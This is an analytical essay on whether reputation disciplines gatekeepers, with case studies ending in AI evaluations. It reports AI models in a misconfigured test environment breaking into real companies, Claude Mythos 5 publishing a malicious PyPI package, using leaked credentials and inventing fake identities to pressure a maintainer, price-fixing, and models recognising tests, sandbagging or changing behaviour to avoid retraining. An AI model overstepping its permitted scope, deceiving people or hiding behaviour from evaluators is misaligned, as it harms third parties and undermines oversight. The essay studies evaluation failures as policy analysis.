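Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided most of this problem by studying British cases. Until about 2011, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange made no announcement until they had finished investigating and set the penalty. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and the fine on the same day. Because shareholders in Britain rarely sued, investors also had few later damages to estimate.

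Armour and colleagues studied how the share prices of penalised companies responded to all 341 enforcement announcements from January 2001 to January 2011. On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but it arose only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. Announcements about harm to third parties, such as weak controls against money laundering, had no effect on share prices. An earlier version of the paper, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011), described the effect of these third-party announcements as "if anything, a weakly positive" one.

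The size of the reputational loss was unrelated to the size of the fine, which suggests that investors did not judge the severity of the misconduct by the fine alone. Armour and colleagues also tested and rejected the explanation that the companies lost value only because they had to stop a profitable practice. But they note that a larger study of American lawsuits found smaller reputational losses, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

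The comparison between victims is observational. A bank that mis-sells insurance to its customers differs in many ways from one that fails to check for money laundering, and mis-selling might reveal more about how the bank is run. Still, the researchers found the same pattern in two very different settings, pollution in the United States and financial misconduct in Britain.

None of these studies provides evidence about wrongdoing that stayed hidden. Armour and colleagues included every case that the two British bodies announced, even those that ended in a settlement, so the sample does not favour cases that attracted press attention, but it leaves out everything the regulators missed. That omission matters more for judging deterrence than for measuring the loss after exposure, because the chance of getting caught may well be lower when the victims don't know who harmed them.

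#### What this means for gatekeepers

Suppose an evaluator passes a dangerous AI model that then harms members of the public. The evaluator's customer is the developer, and the victims may have no dealings with either. If the evaluator's customers reacted as a polluting factory's customers do, it would lose little business.

There is a good argument that gatekeepers differ from polluting factories. Buyers can learn little about a factory's steel from its pollution, but a missed hazard is a defect in the judgment that a gatekeeper sells, no matter who is harmed. Many clients left ChuoAoyama after the Kanebo fraud, even though they were not victims of it.

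That argument depends on customers wanting accurate judgments. ChuoAoyama's clients needed an auditor that their own investors would believe. A developer may want the same if its customers or insurers read the evaluator's reports. If the developer mainly wants a document that lets a release go ahead, an evaluator that missed a hazard has still delivered what the developer paid for. Most of the penalty would then have to come from fines, damages or a regulator. Armour and colleagues concluded in a VoxEU column that regulatory penalties should be much greater when misconduct harms third parties.

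### Car inspectors whose customers want to pass

In vehicle inspection, customers want a favourable verdict and other people bear the harm if it is wrong. California requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested and lets them use private garages, many of which also sell repairs. A driver whose car wrongly passes saves money, while everyone breathes the extra pollution.

Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found from records of individual inspections that the market generally gave inspectors a reason to help cars pass. Inspectors' behaviour also varied with how their firm was organised, in ways consistent with economic theories of owners' and employees' incentives.

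Hubbard's later study found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed them. Demand for a station also responded to its failure rate across all its customers, so a strict inspector risked losing other customers as well as the drivers who had failed. Hubbard suggests that demand was so sensitive because drivers believed that stations differed greatly.

Reputation works well in this market in the sense that customers learn about sellers and choose accordingly. Drivers who avoid stations with high failure rates are also less likely to meet a garage that fails clean cars to sell repairs. Stations therefore lose business for false alarms, which drivers pay for, but gain business for missing hazards that drivers don't pay for. This is close to Prendergast's model of officials whose clients complain only about refusals, except that drivers can also take their business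 elsewhere.

Some of the 30% difference may have innocent causes. A driver whose car failed might have sold it, or gone to a specialist for the repair and had the next test there. Those explanations account less well for the effect of a station's overall failure rate, although stations in some areas may have tested older cars.

Hubbard's data include routine inspections that nobody ever questioned, which largely avoids the problem of studying only exposed errors. But the data record test results rather than the cars' true condition, so they cannot show directly which passes were wrong.

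In *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (2012), Pierce and Snyder inferred that many were from what happened when a state tightened its emissions limits. Cars that would have passed under the old limit were now at risk of failing, yet more than half of them passed immediately after the change. Legitimate repairs could not explain such a quick improvement, but inspectors have some discretion in how they run a test. The number of readings also dropped sharply at the legal limit, much as the auditors' readings in Gujarat were bunched just inside it.

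The method can show that a market produces false passes without anyone catching an inspector, but it gives drivers and regulators little basis for punishing anyone because it cannot identify a particular false pass or the station responsible. Pierce and Snyder counted 27 states that license several private firms to do inspections, letting drivers choose between them, and 11 that run the stations themselves. Inspectors at state-run stations have less to gain from a returning customer, though they may also have little to gain from testing more carefully.

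## Case reports: breast implants, building cladding and a misconfigured AI test environment

Unlike car inspection records, a case report starts from one known error and follows it from the day the gatekeeper made it to any losses the gatekeeper suffered. Case reports therefore provide evidence about what happens after an error is exposed, but little about how often errors are exposed.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

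Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants in more than 60 countries. European law barred it from selling them without approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess medical devices. Manufacturers choose their notified body and pay its fees. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company.

The approved design used medical-grade silicone gel, but from 2001 at the latest, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from TÜV Rheinland. According to the European Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave staff time to hide the evidence. The auditors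 never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants themselves examined.

The fraud stayed hidden for about nine years, until patients' injuries exposed it. French surgeons noticed that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often, and in March 2010 inspectors from the French regulator, which had the power to search the premises, went to the factory and found the unapproved gel.

Tracing the failure to TÜV Rheinland took much longer. A surgeon who removes a burst implant can see who made it but learns nothing about what the auditor did. PIP went into liquidation in 2010, which gave women looking for compensation a reason to sue the auditor, and judges then disagreed for years about whether it had done anything wrong:

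- In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland negligent.
- In 2015 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment and held that the company had met its obligations.
- In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read business records. They did have to act on any evidence that a device might not comply.
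- In 2018 France's highest civil court annulled the Aix judgment, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

TÜV Rheinland had a serious defence, since PIP had set out to deceive it. Elisabeth Schmitt, the German patient in the European case, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved silicone, but she lost in the German courts. In France, judges with the power to demand documents took eleven years to settle on an answer, so a manufacturer choosing a notified body in 2011 could hardly have known how much to blame TÜV Rheinland.

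The company's most visible losses were legal. In 2017, for example, the Toulon court ordered it to pay €60 million, roughly 3% of its revenue that year, in interim payments to about 20,000 women. Meanwhile, its revenue grew from about €1.3 billion in 2010 to about €2.1 billion in 2019, the year it won approval to assess devices under the European Union's stricter new rules.

Revenue is a crude measure here, because most of it comes from other work, such as inspecting cars and industrial plants, and it might have grown faster without the scandal. The reputational penalty may still have been small, because device manufacturers need a notified body's approval by law and few patients know which one approved their implant. Partnoy described this kind of demand, which regulation creates regardless of the gatekeeper's reputation. The EU responded mainly by changing the auditors' duties, and its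 new rules require surprise visits at least once every five years.

### The certificate for Grenfell Tower's cladding

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. Flames spread quickly up the outside through aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Builders had added the panels during a recent refurbishment.

More than nine years earlier, in January 2008, the British Board of Agrément had issued a certificate for these panels. Manufacturers pay the board to assess and certify their building products, and architects and local building inspectors rely on the certificates. The certificate said that the panels could be regarded as meeting Class 0, the fire standard that official guidance in England set for the outer surface of tall buildings.

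The manufacturer, Arconic, sold the panels in a flat, riveted form and in a folded form called a cassette. From 2005 it had test results showing that cassettes burned very dangerously, but it did not give the results to the board. The certificate covered both forms, and the panels on Grenfell Tower were cassettes.

Others also knew the material was dangerous. In a 2001 test for the British government, panels with this kind of core burned violently, and officials kept the results confidential. Several organisations can therefore know about a hazard without it becoming public in a way that hurts the gatekeeper who approved the material.

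The public inquiry published its final report in September 2024, seven years after the fire. It was unusually well placed to attribute blame because it could compel witnesses and read internal emails. It concluded that dishonest strategies by Arconic and by Kingspan, an insulation manufacturer, had succeeded largely because the board was incompetent and did not follow its own system of checks. It also found that the board had failed to manage a conflict between attracting customers and investigating their products rigorously, and that its staff had been too willing to accommodate manufacturers.

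That diagnosis resembles Hubbard's findings about Californian garages, where inspectors who passed more cars won more business. Unlike Hubbard, the inquiry could document how the pressure affected a particular certificate.

The inquiry criticised many organisations besides the board, including the government, the local council, the building's managers, the architects, the contractors, the fire consultants and the manufacturers. In February 2025 the government began investigating whether to bar seven companies from public contracts over their part in the disaster. The seven included the manufacturers whose products the board had certified, but not the board itself.

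It also kept certifying building products after the fire. Some manufacturers may have gone elsewhere or paid less for its certificates, which would be hard to see from outside. But the gatekeeper survived one of the worst failures in the history of British building safety, and stayed in business even after an official inquiry had called it incompetent.

### Irregular's open test environment

TÜV Rheinland and the British Board of Agrément each made errors that took about nine years to come to light and several more to be traced to them. Irregular, the security company that tests AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, made an error that came to light within months, and its clients named it almost immediately. Its case therefore comes closer to isolating the final question of whether customers punish a gatekeeper once they know about its error.

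In a typical exercise, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from the computer network of a made-up company. Developers often lower a model's safeguards for these tests to learn what it could do without them. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which the company Irregular published in August 2026, describes running thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

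The developers told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. In a small number of runs, models went beyond the simulation and broke into the systems of real companies unconnected to the test. Irregular had also given one fictional company a name that matched a real web domain, which it attributed to "human oversight", and some models mistook the real company for their target.

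#### How the error surfaced

Irregular did not discover the problem through its own checks. Anthropic's original disclosure covered three companies whose systems the models had entered. Anthropic could reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

The error surfaced because of a separate incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026: its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 23 July Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It told Irregular on 27 July and published its findings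 on 30 July.

The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those searched. In the most serious, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

In September Anthropic reported that its first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR's planned review of the incidents, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude read the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and this turned up no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

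The January incident therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, even though the transcripts recorded all the AI models' actions and anyone with access could have searched them at any time. A building inspector, by contrast, may leave no record of what he overlooked. In the diligence condition, a complete record does little to raise *s*, the chance that an error surfaces, until somebody has a reason to read it.

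The dates also show how much depended on the developers.

| Developer | When the incidents happened | When they became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (fourth incident found) | January 2026 | 9 September |
| Anthropic (first three found) | April onwards | 30 July |
| Google (three incidents) | May | 18 September |
| Meta | Early July | 6 August |
| OpenAI | No date given | 4 August |

EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* gives the date of Meta's incident, and Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026) gives the date of Anthropic's update.

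Google's case is the most awkward for Irregular. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google confirmed its incidents only after the *Wall Street Journal* found out about them. A spokesperson for Irregular told Sabin that Irregular had notified all "relevant labs" in late July. If those labs included Google, Irregular knew in early August that at least four developers had been affected, while the public knew of three.

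Yet Irregular would not tell reporters whether the list was complete. When a journalist asked in early August whether the problem had affected other clients, a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and the company could not "go into further details", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. About a week later, Irregular wrote in its own account that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers" before publishing. Google had not commented publicly at that point.

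There may be an innocent explanation, since testing contracts often include confidentiality terms and a client might reasonably expect to announce its own security incident. But an outsider who read Irregular's account in August would have had no reason to suspect that a fourth developer was involved. When an evaluator leaves disclosure to its clients, an error that also embarrasses them may stay private for as long as they prefer. In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accused Google of keeping quiet "for months". If Google first heard about the incidents in late July, it kept quiet for closer to seven weeks.

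A similar failure at the UK AI Security Institute came to light much faster. The institute had deliberately given models internet access for a cybersecurity test, and some took actions outside the intended limits. OpenAI (2026), whose model caused two of the 19 events, reports that the test started on 25 July and the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff contained the activity within about an hour.

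The institute then published the number of events, the models involved and the times of detection, and committed to an independent review. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* contrasts this with Irregular's account, which omitted the total number of incidents. The comparison suggests that better monitoring could have exposed Irregular's error sooner. It is imperfect because the institute's test began four days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, when anyone running such tests had new reason to be watchful, and because a government body has no paying clients to protect.

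#### Who took the blame

Anthropic named Irregular in its July disclosure but avoided condemning it. It attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. It wrote that many factors had contributed, but that "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture" it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

A blameless postmortem looks for the causes of a failure without looking for someone to punish. Engineers like the practice because people are more willing to report their mistakes when they don't fear punishment. It makes a gatekeeper's errors more likely to surface but reduces the reputational penalty for each one. Anthropic's language may have made it easier for Irregular to cooperate with the investigation, and it gave other clients little reason to leave.

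The other developers varied in how directly they implicated Irregular. OpenAI named the company and blamed a misconfiguration in its testing environment. The Record reported that Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* adds that Meta attributed the internet access to a configuration error by the testing firm. Meta's statement to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, was vaguer and only compared its model's behaviour with earlier incidents at other companies. Google's head of security engineering referred to "our training partner".

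Everyone therefore knew whose test environment it was within about two weeks of Anthropic's first search. It was less clear how much of the fault was Irregular's. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have checked the internet connections beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Irregular accepted part of the responsibility but pointed to how its customers' software was set up, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026).

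Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, was more direct at a Bloomberg event in November. According to EconoTimes, he said that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and cited time pressures. He added that the company had corrected the problem the same day, which must mean the day Irregular learned of it, because the earliest known incident was in January.

Blame also moved towards the models and the companies that built them. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of its models' training. By September it had concluded that its models had behaved recklessly and been too ready to believe they were in a simulation. It still thought the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

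Some outside experts criticised the developers more than the evaluator. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the developers had not been monitoring their models in real time. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead expected the loss of trust to cause business problems for the developers. Neither comment was about Irregular's ability to win clients. Causation was diffuse here too, but less so than at Grenfell, because people could identify the gatekeeper even though they could also find good reasons to blame somebody else.

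Irregular and its critics disagreed even about how many errors there were. Irregular wrote that the later disclosures concerned the same underlying issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario", and that the incidents were "not materially separate". But Anthropic had said that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause did not turn several incidents into one. He also complained that outside readers could not check any of the claims in Irregular's account.

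Irregular is partly right. If one wrong setting affects a thousand tests, clients judging the company's carefulness should count one mistake, not a thousand. But the setting went unnoticed for roughly six months, through tests for at least four developers, which is evidence of poor monitoring as well as a configuration error.

Irregular also said that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Readers can't turn that into a count without the total number of simulations. A rate just below one in 10,000 would mean about ten incidents in 100,000 simulations, or about a hundred in a million.

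#### Whether Irregular lost anything

No client has publicly left Irregular. In the post where it blamed Irregular's misconfiguration, OpenAI also said it looked forward to continuing the partnership. Anthropic thanked the company and looked forward to their joint work on security. Google's statement described working with Irregular on changes to its testing. Omer Nevo, Irregular's chief technology officer, told Globes that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had become stronger (*Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, 2026).

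Nevo has an interest in saying so, and gave the interview before Google's incidents became public. Nevo also said that Google and OpenAI "have become our clients", but the company did not gain them as customers after the scandal. Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m* described OpenAI as working closely with Irregular in September 2025, and Google's model was in Irregular's tests by May 2026.

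Investors do not seem to have been put off either. When Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025, a source close to the deal put its value at $450 million (Brandom, 2025, *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models*). On 23 September 2026, five days after Google's confirmation, Globes reported that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading a new round at a valuation of $1.5 billion, more than three times as much. Globes added that the reports about escaping models had "generated a buzz" around the business.

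That round was not final, and Globes warned that its size and investors could still change. Irregular did not respond to the newspaper's questions, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the round closed. The figure is therefore evidence only of what some investors were prepared to discuss two months after the first disclosure.

The lack of a penalty fits Armour and colleagues' finding that companies suffered no reputational loss when their misconduct harmed only third parties. The models had broken into companies that were neither Irregular's clients nor its investors. Irregular said it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems or data. Woodward thought this was probably true but could mislead readers, because the companies the models had breached were not customers.

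The victims' main remedy would be legal action. In August, The Record asked Irregular and the three developers whether any affected organisation was considering it and whether law enforcement had been in touch, but none of them answered. Damages could still be very expensive for Irregular, as they were for TÜV Rheinland.

Clients may have had sensible reasons to stay. Irregular had fixed the fault and promised to expand manual review of the models' actions, recheck the names of fictional companies and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. A developer that left might end up with an evaluator that had not learned from a similar failure. Specialist evaluators are also scarce, and a replacement would need time to build comparable tests while the developer's release date approached. Barnett's argument about switching costs applies to AI evaluators as well as to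 established certifiers.

The clients also shared responsibility for the error. If Anthropic had dropped Irregular over a monitoring failure, people might have asked why Anthropic had not noticed the same activity in its own transcripts. Clients in that position have reason to describe the problem as one for the whole industry, and several did.

They did ask for more care in future. Anthropic introduced requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope, isolation and monitoring of outside tests. Defenders of reputation could fairly call this discipline, because clients can influence a gatekeeper without leaving, and Irregular may have tightened its procedures for fear that they would leave. But the new requirements apply to careful and careless partners alike, so they make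 future carelessness harder without penalizing past carelessness.

#### How much weight the case can bear

Irregular's experience suggests that exposure and attribution may not be enough to discipline gatekeepers. If clients don't leave or pay less after a public error, *L* in the diligence condition is close to zero, and raising the chance of exposure barely increases the incentive to take care. But several features of the case limit how far it applies to evaluators in general.

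Irregular's error was a failure of containment, and nobody has shown that it told a developer a dangerous model was safe. A developer might forgive a badly sealed test environment and still drop an evaluator whose verdict turned out to be wrong. Poor containment can also distort results, because a model that attacked a real company was no longer doing the task Irregular wanted to measure. But so few runs were affected that the overall results probably changed very little.

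This difference also made the evaluator's error unusually easy to expose. Each intrusion had a date, a transcript and an identifiable victim, all of which may be missing when a safety verdict is wrong. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens after an evaluator's error becomes public than of how likely an ordinary missed hazard is to become public.

A valuation is also a poor measure of clients' trust. Investors were pricing Irregular's future profits in a fast-growing market, and the summer's incidents had made the dangers of AI agents much better known. That could raise demand for every security evaluator, including Irregular. If Irregular would have been worth $2 billion without the incidents, they cost it $500 million even though its valuation more than tripled. No comparable evaluator has a public share price that could help estimate what Irregular would otherwise have been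 worth.

Public statements also reveal little about what clients do in private. A developer could give Irregular fewer tests, pay it less or start building its own environments without announcing it. Large companies seldom publicly criticize a supplier they need, so polite language in a joint investigation is weak evidence that they still trust it.

Finally, by early December 2026 only four months had passed since Anthropic's first disclosure. Most of ChuoAoyama's clients stayed until a regulator suspended it, more than a year after the Kanebo fraud became public, so anyone studying the firm after four months would have concluded that its reputation was safe. But no regulator has suspended Irregular, so its clients have not had that reason to leave.

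## Whether missed hazards in frontier models come to light

When an evaluator wrongly judges a model safe, the mistake may not leave a trail as Irregular's did. It then comes to light only if someone sees the danger while the model is in use, runs a better test or searches old records.

The same summer's incidents revealed one such error. While investigating how its models had reached the internet, Anthropic found that one of them, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much worse than its pre-release tests had suggested.

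### What the tests of Claude Mythos 5 missed

Anthropic released the model in June 2026 in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has filters that block dangerous requests on subjects such as cyberattacks. A small number of vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant filters removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the release to report its tests, rated the risk of serious harm from misaligned behaviour (actions its developers did not intend) as "very low".

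Four outside organisations had tested how the model behaved or how much it could do alone:

- METR set it 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that it probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its hacking skills and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. The model never started any. When testers placed it partway through a sabotage attempt, however, it carried on 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Claude Mythos Preview and 1% for two other Claude models.
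- Meridian Labs, a non-profit, worked with AISI on 173 simulated scenarios, in which the model behaved about as well as the best recent Claude models.
- Andon Labs had it run a simulated vending-machine business. It started a price-fixing scheme, which neither of the rival models did, after describing price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation".

On 24 July Anthropic found in its stored transcripts that Mythos 5 had attacked real outsiders, which none of these results had suggested it would do. In one of Irregular's exercises, the model had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all run by security companies that check new packages for malware. One company's system leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the company's live database.

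The data transfers that alerted AISI's security staff four days later had gone through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

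In September Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Luck played a large part in both discoveries. If Irregular had sealed its test environment properly, Mythos 5 could not have reached PyPI, and a transcript of it attacking a fictional company would have looked like a model doing the exercise. One evaluator's containment error exposed a hazard that others had missed. AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, and its general security system raised an alert only because the model had used Tor.

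Outsiders saw parts of what happened. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, and the maintainer recognised the code as malicious, but neither had an obvious way to connect the package with a safety evaluation.

One earlier sign was the price-fixing, which Anthropic later cited as a milder form of the reasoning behind the PyPI attack. Another was AISI's own sabotage result, which it had called noteworthy. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also drew attention to the roughly sevenfold rise. Anthropic had discounted the sabotage result because testers had written its first steps. The objection was fair, since a model may never encounter such a situation in use.

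Anthropic's own tests had also given a slight sign of the problem. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that rewarded accepting failure instead of getting around a restriction. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on behaviour tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because staff found it more usable. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably made the model more reckless.

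Anthropic rated its next model, Claude Opus 5, as "very low" risk partly because it had given Fable 5 that rating. It raised Fable 5's rating to "low" only later, after the incidents, citing greater uncertainty. A hidden error can therefore spread when evaluators compare each new model with the last.

Anthropic called the incidents serious and the behaviour more severe than any it had reported in earlier system cards. But it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and says Fable 5's filters would have blocked the attacks it studied in depth. That is somewhat reassuring about Fable 5, the public version, but much less so about Mythos 5, which partners used without the relevant filters.

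### Dangers that appear only in unusual conditions

Anthropic says it missed the problem because it had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality and simulation. Once it knew about the problem, it built a simulated version. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Seven other Claude models did so in 12% to 39% of runs.

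Those rates probably overstate the danger. An AI investigator was trying to provoke bad behaviour in the test, and nobody knows how often real users create the same conditions. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is more informative than any single rate. It shows that a hazard earlier tests barely detected became obvious once someone knew what to look for.

The length of the runs also mattered. Those behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the PyPI transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions. To see how the model's earlier conduct affected its later choices, Anthropic replayed transcripts from just before a harmful action and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

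In another experiment, Anthropic took the messages that the original run of Mythos 5 had received from outside systems and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the messages to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for about 1% in the original run. A short test could therefore find that a model recognises real systems and respects limits, even though it does neither reliably after hours of work.

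A wider range of tests helps, but rare conditions are hard to cover. Anthropic's main behaviour audit starts from about 1,450 scenarios. If a dangerous combination of circumstances arises in one in 10,000 scenarios, an audit of that size has about a 13% chance of including it. A million sessions of ordinary use would include it about 100 times. The hazard is then much more likely to occur after release than before, although someone still has to recognise it.

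Anthropic has since added the failed conditions to its standard tests, which should catch the same fault in future models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that other such behaviour may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

### When models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Before Mythos 5's release, AISI measured this by showing models a transcript of real use alongside an artificial copy and asking which was which, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

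| Model | Correct answers | Share recognised, if it guessed the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84% | 68% |

The last column assumes that a model either identifies the real transcript or picks at random. A model that can answer a direct question may not reason about that question while working. In AISI's main sabotage test, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, which AISI attributes mainly to more realistic test environments.

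However, silence is weak evidence. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. O'Brien also describes experiments in which models deliberately underperformed or changed their behaviour to avoid deletion or retraining.

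A model that recognises a test conceals a hazard only if it then behaves differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator looked at the model's internal activity during audits, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The score was high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether the tests made the model look safer than it is.

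Tests can also overstate a model's danger. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation and used this to justify continuing. In Anthropic's replica of the incident, the model treated the systems or the people as fake in every run with severe harm. They were fake in the replica, so the test may make the model look more dangerous than it would be among systems it recognised as real.

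Newer models did better in the replica, with Opus 5 taking severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise evaluations. The lower rates fit both explanations, so they don't show whether training has reduced the hazard or whether some of it has become harder to see because models recognise the tests.

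Anthropic has some evidence that training plays a part. It took a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued training it with a broader set of exercises in good conduct. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. But these scores also came from simulated scenarios, so the experiment does not rule out that the model scored better partly because it recognized the simulation.

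### Abilities that tests underestimate

A test usually establishes only a minimum for what a model can do, because someone with a better prompt, better tools or more patience might get more out of the model. METR said its 38 tasks were not enough to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities.

Sometimes the measurement is wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic found a fault in a test in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. The runs had used computers with different processors, which affected the results. The company repeated the test with one fixed configuration and about 30 trials per model.

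| Model | Speed-up first published | Speed-up in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1× | 30.8× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4× | 60.8× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8× | 50.7× |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's score changed the most, rising 59%, from 22.3 to 35.5. Anthropic had also misprinted the original score as 16.5, so anyone who relied on the published figure would have underestimated the model by more than half.

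The correction did not push any model over a threshold. Opus 4 came closest, falling just short of the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic treats as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work. The newer models had passed that level long before, and Anthropic had stopped relying on the test to judge risk. The case still shows how a score that understates a model's ability can remain on record until the organisation that ran the test repeats it. An outsider could not have discovered the processor problem from the published scores.

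In the repeat, Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 32.6, well below its predecessor. Its transcripts show that this was because it usually stopped after one further round of improvements. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, and a user who pressed it to continue might get much more than its average score suggests.

Pressing a model does not always raise its score much, though. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into an attack, Anthropic sent Mythos 5 a message to keep going whenever it stopped early. Its average rose only from 10.44 to 10.75 out of 16. This result and the corrected speed-ups are evidence that scores can be too low, but neither involved users discovering a dangerous ability after release, so they don't show that such discoveries are common.

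### When a warning removes the evidence

Finding a dangerous ability before release creates a different problem for the evaluator's record. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and gave it only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that general access would have given attackers ways into nearly all the world's software.

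Part of that warning can be checked. When tested on writing working attacks on flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of attempts, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The test left out some of the browser's defences, but the difference in ability is hard to dispute. But nobody can observe how many criminals would have used the model, or how quickly defenders would have responded.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a small online group gained access without permission on the day of the limited release and kept using the model, though not for cybersecurity. We can learn little from this about what would have happened if any criminal could have paid for access.

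Two months later the public got Fable 5, a slightly stronger model with filters that flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. If no wave of attacks followed, the filters might have prevented one, or there might never have been one to prevent. When a model is released with safeguards, the absence of attacks therefore doesn't show whether the warning that led to the safeguards was right.

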